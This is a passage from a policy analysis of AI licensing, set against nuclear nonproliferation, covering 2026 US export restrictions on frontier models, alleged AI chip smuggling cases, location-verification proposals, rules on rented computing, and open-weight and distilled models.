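Three bills in Congress would go further than current American rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July set duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).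 Trump opposed federal AI legislation as of late September, so none of the three is likely to become law soon.

OpenAI now asks for something milder than the license Altman proposed in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's plan, which would write the state laws into federal law, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen the government center that evaluates frontier models. But an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations and did not think any one developer should decide alone.

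### How the government withdrew two models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Such a model can help a hospital fix its systems or help a criminal attack them. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models." Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners," which the government would help choose. The order said that nothing in this part authorized mandatory licensing or approval before release.

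Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company, from using two models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available version, Fable 5. Lawfare explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

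The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had described a way around one of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. But a senior official told Lawrence (2026) that the company's response to the government's concerns was to blame (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal was justified.

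The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The restrictions had been in place for 18 days.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the legal basis to the Commerce Department's power to tell a company, by confidential letter, that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The letter to Anthropic cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by buyers in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the restriction applied to foreigners from all countries.

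If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, export law may also treat this as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who receives a model's weights has the technology, but a customer who types a question into Fable receives only an answer. The department had said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release.

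The department could reply that a rival can imitate a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. This is a good argument against the letter as it applied to foreigners in the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad, because whether serving them counts as an export is a separate, unsettled question.

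### Why critics call it licensing

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. The think tank argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, though no law gives it this power.

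Dean Ball, who had helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, also criticized the system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called it a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He has since joined OpenAI to work on its policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. A former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS called the approvals "almost vibes-based."

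The export control was a true license requirement for two models while it lasted. GPT-5.6 was different because OpenAI agreed to a request, and no published rule made a wider release illegal. OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly says that under the framework, developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections but know they could face legal and financial retaliation. The critics are therefore right about the practical effect, although the government would have more trouble defending the system in court than the NRC would have defending a reactor license.

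An applicant for a reactor license can read the requirements, answer the staff's questions and ask a court to review a refusal. AI developers have much less guidance. The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details. As of October, it was still unknown which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

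Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees and calls the June action the worst kind of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review.

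### Inside and outside

An American license would bind the few companies that develop frontier models in the United States. The government knows who they are, and six of them sent their chief executives to the White House in September. They need customers, investors and huge data centers, and they would lose a lot if they could not operate legally. OpenAI and Anthropic limited or withdrew their models in June without needing a visit from an inspector.

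Delay also costs developers money. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says they earn most of their money from a new model in the first few months, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts three months, the 12 days OpenAI waited for approval took up about 13 percent of it. Ball adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve only the hundred or so companies the government might approve. A regulator that can delay a release therefore has similar power to one that can shut down a reactor.

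Investors also add some pressure. Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic had to warn investors in its prospectus that its products might bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims," as Duball reports. A company that hid a serious violation from its regulator would risk shareholder lawsuits as well as penalties.

Whether a license would bind smaller American developers depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts most startups, which spares them the paperwork. But it also exempts a well-funded startup that could train a powerful model before earning any revenue.

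An American license would not bind foreign developers unless they need something from the United States. An American regulator can bar a Chinese company from selling to American customers, but it cannot inspect the company's laboratory or stop it from training a model. American restrictions have also given foreign developers a selling point. Lawfare reports that the day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Z.ai promoted the model as free of borders, and a Japanese developer advertised a model as free of export-control risk.

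Chinese developers still have to satisfy their own government. But the Chinese government could approve a model that American officials consider dangerous, and it could build one for itself without asking anybody.

A license also wouldn't bind people who use copied models. They may have stolen the weights, downloaded them legally or imitated a model through distillation, and they can run the copy without contacting the developer. Nor could a license restrict most published research, because the First Amendment protects it as speech.

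A license can still affect outsiders by requiring licensed companies to make theft harder. Khan got his designs from a contractor that the Dutch authorities could have supervised more strictly. An AI license could similarly set conditions on who can copy a model's weights and how closely the developer monitors its staff.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the current framework might miss even large American developers if they decline to take part. A mandatory license would bind those developers, but it would not bind anyone abroad.

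### Falling costs

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, rejected licensing in a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious actors would ignore a license, so the government would have to watch the data centers where people train models. As training became cheaper, dangerous projects would need less computing power, and the government would have to watch more and smaller users in more countries, until there were too many to police.

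They supported this with two figures. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system of a given quality fell by a factor of 44. And they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best models available for download, cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 chips for 60 days, and renting one such chip cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour:

384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

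552,960 × $1.44 ≈ $0.8 million

552,960 × $4.10 ≈ $2.3 million

The estimate of under $1 million therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range. That is reasonable for a large customer, since bulk prices are usually lower. Many organizations could afford even $2.3 million.

Costs have since fallen much faster than in their first example. Epoch AI (September 2026), a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For one set of science questions, the cost per question fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents. These figures are for using a model, but a license for developers would depend more on the cost of training one.

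For training, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would be far cheaper to match in four years:

$1 billion ÷ 6⁴ ≈ $770,000

At the older rate of about 1.7-fold a year (44-fold in seven years), it would still cost about $115 million. The newer figure strengthens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. The cost could fall sooner than that figure implies, because it leaves out cheaper chips, or later, because outsiders would have to learn the methods that leading companies now keep secret.

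But while the cost of matching an old model has fallen, the cost of training a frontier model has risen to around $1 billion. Few organizations can afford that at any given time, and a license could cover them. A criminal group could ignore the license, but it would still need the money and a data center. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They write that a license for only the most powerful models might be more feasible and could buy "a few years of time," but would require either voluntary compliance by every capable developer or extraordinary government powers.

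Lawmakers will struggle to define the frontier by computing power. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relies only on this threshold may miss some of the most capable models. Lowering the threshold each year would cover more and more small developers, as Kapoor and Narayanan warned. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers avoids much of this problem because a company's size is easier to measure.

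Kapoor and Narayanan also objected that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. If thousands of applications use the same model, they share its security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer can be rejected by every employer that uses the model. Licensed companies would also have more influence over the rules. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) identifies this danger in the 2026 framework, which the government designs with developers and which does not define who can become a trusted partner. Large companies could use it to keep competitors out.

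The June restrictions did little to help the largest companies, though. Anthropic lost its newest products for more than two weeks, and Altman announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news." Large developers would probably benefit from a predictable license that small competitors could not afford, but they have more to fear from an unpredictable one. A threshold high enough to exempt small developers would reduce the problem of affordability, and published criteria would reduce both that problem and the unpredictability.

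How long a license delays a developer also depends on who the developer is. On the sixfold estimate, a group with $1 million might need about four years to train a model that matches a $1 billion one. Chinese companies would need much less time. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who thought that Chinese AI was only 7 to 10 months behind, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that abilities like those of Mythos were available elsewhere or soon would be. If a Chinese developer then publishes its model, the group with $1 million can download it instead of training its own.

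Several months could still be valuable for computer security. While only trusted partners have a model like Mythos, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get a similar tool. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work and directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. Those organizations are often slow to update their systems, so some would probably still be exposed after 10 months.

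## How do AI chips and models spread outside official control?

A developer not bound by an American license still needs either chips to train a model or a copy of one that someone else has trained. Smugglers and thieves supply some chips and models. Others spread legally, because companies can rent chips in foreign data centers and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Only the smuggling and theft resemble Khan's trade and can be prosecuted.

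| Route | What the recipient gets | Position under American law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Computing power to keep | Crime |
| Stolen trade secrets | Know-how | Crime |
| Stolen model weights | A working model | Crime |
| Distillation | An imitation of a model | Usually a breach of the developer's terms; further liability unsettled |
| Rented computing abroad | Temporary use of chips | Lawful in small amounts; large amounts for Chinese companies may need a license |
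| Open-weight release | A working model | Lawful |

The United States has required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most of the known smuggling cases involve chips designed by Nvidia, which dominates the market. The policy has changed several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip and weaker ones, and began to decide case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Some of the chips allegedly smuggled in the criminal cases below are H200s, which an exporter could now apply to sell to China, though selling them there without a license is still a crime.

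### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the case and states that all its factual claims are allegations.

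Prosecutors say the scheme depended on a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives which servers to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 claimed in false documents that it would use the servers itself, then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

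Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to the press release, at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The release does not say that all of the servers went there.

Super Micro had a compliance team to prevent such diversions, but the defendants allegedly deceived it too. When the team audited Company-1's storage in August 2025, the real servers had already left for China, and the defendants had replaced them with thousands of nonworking replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, a Commerce Department inspector saw some of the same replicas, which Sun and another broker had relabeled beforehand while a surveillance camera recorded them. GAO's sham companies had once fooled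 a licensing official with an empty office, but these inspectors saw a warehouse full of what looked like the right equipment.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, EconoTimes reports. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is due in court in spring 2027. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

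Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Nobody has yet tested the larger figures at trial.

### Other cases

A Florida case involved a much smaller operation. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal. Two shipments allegedly took 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, which included ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China to fund the scheme.

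On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) said that Lui had sold the servers to the Chinese government.

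Sellers sometimes stop an order themselves. In October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers from a Californian supplier for about $170 million, and later paid more than $20 million of it. During the compliance review, he asked the supplier to copy two associates on its emails. The supplier noticed that one of them had a company in China and that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then could not verify the Thai buyer, and the sale fell through. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

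The supplier and the chipmaker could catch this because the alleged smugglers were careless outsiders. In a Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that insiders helped. On August 24, 2026, they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) explains that both companies require a visit to the buyer's data center for orders of more than eight servers. The manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took colleagues to a data center where the buyer had rented far too little space, and the manager then allegedly reported the inspection as complete. According to prosecutors, 74 servers reached China, some of them through Indonesia and Japan. Officials seized the other 56 at Taiwan's border.

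Breaking American export rules is not itself a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to rely mainly on laws against forgery and breach of trust. Malaysian police had a similar problem with the factory that made Khan's centrifuge parts. Taiwanese prosecutors at least had other charges available, and they are seeking prison terms of up to five years for seven of the nine defendants.

Mills reports that a B300 server sells for around $1 million in China, about twice the American price. On 74 servers the markup would be roughly $37 million, split among everyone who had to keep the sales secret. Salaried employees may find a share of that hard to refuse, and a company that audits its customers has to trust such employees to do the auditing.

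### How many chips reach China

No government publishes a count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They relied on press reports of smuggling deals and other public signs of the trade, which are too limited to support a narrower range.

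In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its export rules that spring. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade. They counted only deals they could document, so the true total was probably higher.

The Super Micro indictment offers a rough check on both. The Thai order works out at about $227,000 per server, and Mills's figures imply about $500,000 for a newer one. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips. The $510 million worth of servers diverted in spring 2025 would then have contained:

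$510 million ÷ $500,000 × 8 ≈ 8,000 chips

$510 million ÷ $227,000 × 8 ≈ 18,000 chips

If the allegation is true, one scheme moved about 10,000 chips in three weeks, roughly equal to CNAS's low estimate for all of 2024. The trade may have grown between the two years, but 10,000 now looks too low for a full year. The same shipments would make up about half of the Financial Times's $1 billion figure.

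American lawmakers are examining a case that may be much bigger. Megaspeed reportedly made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion worth of chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. If a tenth of those chips were diverted, they would be worth more than twice the $510 million in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the investigation. So far there is too little public evidence on Megaspeed to include it in any estimate.

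### Inspectors and location checks

BIS is small for the job. Its fiscal 2025 budget of $191 million had to cover every kind of controlled goods. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, but the servers allegedly diverted in those three weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice either sum. CNAS found that the agency had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, while the NRC keeps more than one inspector at a single nuclear power plant.

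More officers would help, but the replicas in the Super Micro case show that an officer can visit the right warehouse and still miss the diversion. Some members of Congress therefore want to use the chips themselves to help prove their location. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. The Commerce Department could choose among on-site inspections, statements from companies and "ping-based" checks.

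In a ping-based check, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip must be within 1,000 km of Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer, and a replica would not answer at all. A busy network can cause false alarms by making a chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot make the signal travel faster.

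The chip industry doubts that such checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Still, Foster would be taking a considerable risk if he had invented the conversation, since Nvidia could deny it.

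The wording of the bill may matter more than the technology. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the department settle for "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for two inspections. Rehman also objects that the department would have a full year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

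In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduced a report that senators would add the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The act was still under consideration in mid-November. It would apply to chips exported after the requirement takes effect, so location checks would probably do little about chips already abroad.

### New rules for Southeast Asia

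On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, without giving the usual advance notice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found that the five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, Johnson reports. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

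The rule lets officials review a buyer before the chips leave. They had no such chance in one Los Angeles case, where the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and, according to EconoTimes, neither required a license at the time. But a false buyer can deceive the official reading an application, much as Super Micro's auditors were allegedly deceived. Smugglers may also turn to countries not on the list. The Taiwanese scheme allegedly used Japan as well as Indonesia.

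The exemption for American buyers could cause trouble too. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had bought advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Whether such a company counts as American under the rule depends on where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so officials will have to find out who really owns it.

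### Renting chips abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could often rent the same chip in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stayed in place, and the customer received only the results of the computation. Unlike a chip smuggler, a data center's owner can end a customer's access at any time, but a customer who has trained a model on rented chips keeps the model.

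Congress tried to end such rentals before the agency did. The House has passed two versions of a Remote Access Security Act. The first stalled in the Senate, and the second has met resistance from industry and foreign governments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. That requirement covered chips that Chinese companies bought, but not most of those they rented.

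The November rule covers rented computing power by controlling the chips that supply it. An exporter or data center needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

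The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, has a score of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers, so a Chinese startup can still rent enough chips to run a business or train a modest model, but developers train frontier models on tens of thousands. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them fit under the limit. Data centers that work together as one count as a single data center.

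Data centers that already rented more than this to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Morrison Foerster describes some of the agency's legal claims about earlier rentals as contestable. IAPS's paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, written before the rule, argued that a new law would put the agency's authority over rented computing beyond doubt.

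Whether an exporter or data center needs a license depends on what it knows. Under export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a company cannot avoid the rule just by refusing to ask. But like catch-all controls, the rule is weak against a customer with a believable story.

### Stolen know-how and leaked weights

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, is the closest parallel to Khan's years in Amsterdam. For about a year from May 2022, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account. They described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to run its AI supercomputers. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, without telling Google about either. Google learned of the earlier copying only in late 2023, after it noticed later uploads and heard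 that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the files could not be secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access is a security weakness because any of those employees could take the files.

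Ding took knowledge of how to build and run the machines, which a company would need years and a great deal of money to use, but stolen model weights can be used immediately. The best-known leak of weights began in February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers it approved individually. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but too many people already had them. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the next version, so within five months the public had received similar models through a leak and a lawful release.

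Distillation requires only a customer's access to the model, without any theft or leak. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That would break Anthropic's terms of use, but it is less clear which crime it would be. Anthropic competes with these developers and favors strict export controls, so it had an interest in publicizing the accusation. It also had the account records, which outsiders could not have examined.

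### Published models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards with further training. Publishing weights is nevertheless legal under American law. The only standing export control on weights came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That control covered certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Officials who want to keep a particular model from foreigners now have to act against its developer directly, as they did with Anthropic in June.

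Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they had trailed the frontier by about three months on average. The best open-weight models now come from China, and the experts cited by IAPS put Chinese AI as a whole 7 to 10 months behind. The two figures may differ partly because developers tune some models to score well on benchmarks, which makes them look more capable than they are. On either figure, a capability that only a few American companies have today will probably be available for download within a year.

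Many people use these models. In *State of AI* (2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models, analyzed about 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). By late 2025, open-weight models handled around a third of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13 percent over the year studied and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to try new models, so open-weight models probably have a smaller share of the whole market. But its records leave out people who run downloaded models on their own computers, and nobody has a good count of them.

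A developer could also train a model on smuggled chips and then lawfully release it. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek, which publishes its models, was developing its next one with smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere. Three months later, prosecutors described the replicas in Company-1's warehouse. The indictment has no known connection to DeepSeek, but it makes such a deception easier to believe. People who download a model trained this way break no export rule, and seizing the chips afterward would not remove their copies.

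## Does the nuclear lesson carry over to AI?

People who smuggle chips or steal model weights would no more apply for an AI license than Khan's customers applied for a nuclear one. The argument that licensing can't reach them has three steps:

1. A license works by threatening something its holder wants to keep.
2. Illicit suppliers hold nothing under license.
3. So licensing binds the compliant, and other tools must handle the rest.

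This is about right for the people who run a smuggling network, but less convincing for the companies they buy and steal from, which often do have something to lose.

### Does a license work only by threat?

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for an AI licensing agency that "could take that license away." Nuclear history supports using the threat of losing a license against large operators, because the Davis-Besse shutdown cost FirstEnergy far more than its fines did.

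But licensing also screens people before they get a license. GAO's sham companies had no business to lose, and three of their five applications still failed because officials visited or planned to. Screening works on dishonest applicants as long as they need the license to get what they want. GAO's investigators needed a license, or a good forgery, because honest sellers asked for one. Someone with smuggled chips can train a model on them without a license. An AI license would therefore screen more people if chip sellers and data centers had to ask for it before serving a large customer.

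The threat of losing a license may be weaker for AI. A power company that loses its license cannot take the reactor abroad, and the NRC can take back the nuclear material. An AI developer that lost its license would still have the model's weights and could send a copy to another country. The regulator would need power over the weights as well as the business.

### Do illicit suppliers have nothing to lose?

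Khan's laboratory had no license, and traders such as Henk Slebos had no plant that a government could close. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* summarizes a thesis by Christopher Clary, who wrote that the network put all the keys to a nuclear weapon "outside of state oversight and control." Clary also found that the network grew out of Pakistan's own procurement network, so Pakistan's government was unlikely to threaten it with the loss of a license.

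Most illicit brokers hold nothing under license, but many of the manufacturers they buy from do. The Dutch firms that sold rotor tubes to the Khan network and the Japanese company that sold it measuring equipment also had ordinary customers and needed their governments' goodwill. The same is true in the AI chip cases. Prosecutors have accused a co-founder of Super Micro and an Nvidia manager of helping smugglers, and both companies depend on American permission to export.

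Threatening those manufacturers helps only if they can recognize a bad customer. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese firms use shell companies to get past checks at foundries, the factories that make chips. A foundry fooled by a shell company will fill the order no matter how much it fears the regulator.

### Must other tools handle all the rest?

The conclusion assumes that a license can deal only with the licensee's own conduct. American nuclear regulators have mostly acted on that assumption. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes a plant that would have enriched uranium with lasers, using an Australian process called Silex. GE Hitachi applied to the NRC for a license in 2009. The company boasted that the plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, which suggested that a secret copy would be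 harder to find. If the plant made money, other countries might also try to develop the technology.

The NRC held that its only role in nonproliferation was to oversee how GE Hitachi handled classified information. It left everything else to the executive branch, which ignored the issue. The company's own assessment of the danger was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of biographies of the people who wrote it. The NRC granted the license in September 2012, after three years of review.

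Acton does not claim that a proper assessment would have concluded against licensing the plant. The questions were hard and some of the answers were secret, but the license application gave the government an obvious occasion to ask them. Before a developer publishes a new training method, an AI regulator could similarly ask whether the method will make dangerous models cheaper for everyone else to build. Constitutional protection for published research would limit what an American regulator could do with the answer.

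### Guarding secrets

Licensing can hinder illicit spread most directly by requiring companies to guard what thieves want. The Dutch arrangements failed to stop Khan from copying designs at a contractor, but stricter ones exist. The enrichment plants in the United States and France use Urenco centrifuges as a "black box," Acton reports. The companies that operate them never learn the classified details, so their employees cannot copy the designs.

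A developer could similarly let most of its staff use a model without letting them copy the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed licensing the development of the riskiest models as well as their release, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before its release.

Preventing a theft would do more good in AI than it would have in the nuclear case. Pakistan had to buy thousands of parts and build a plant before it could use Khan's designs, whereas a thief with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately. But no security lasts forever, and Soviet spies got past that of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work is reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, infers from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader matched the project's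 secrecy. Some knowledge is also already public, as Kapoor and Narayanan noted in a 2023 essay for AI as Normal Technology, because several organizations share their entire code and training methods.

### Making unlicensed work suspect

If every legal plant has a license, an investigator who finds an unlicensed one does not have to prove what it is for. Running an unlicensed reactor in the United States is a crime whatever the owner's intentions. Countries' duty to declare their nuclear plants likewise removes the need to prove intent. The IAEA found that Libya had breached this duty by providing information about its pilot centrifuge plant late, and did not have to show that Libya wanted a bomb.

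A licensing rule is useful only if someone finds the unlicensed plant. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear weapons materials leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose hidden work from tiny amounts. The rule also has to cover the activity. Malaysia's nuclear licensing law did not cover centrifuge parts, so making them there without a license did not look suspicious.

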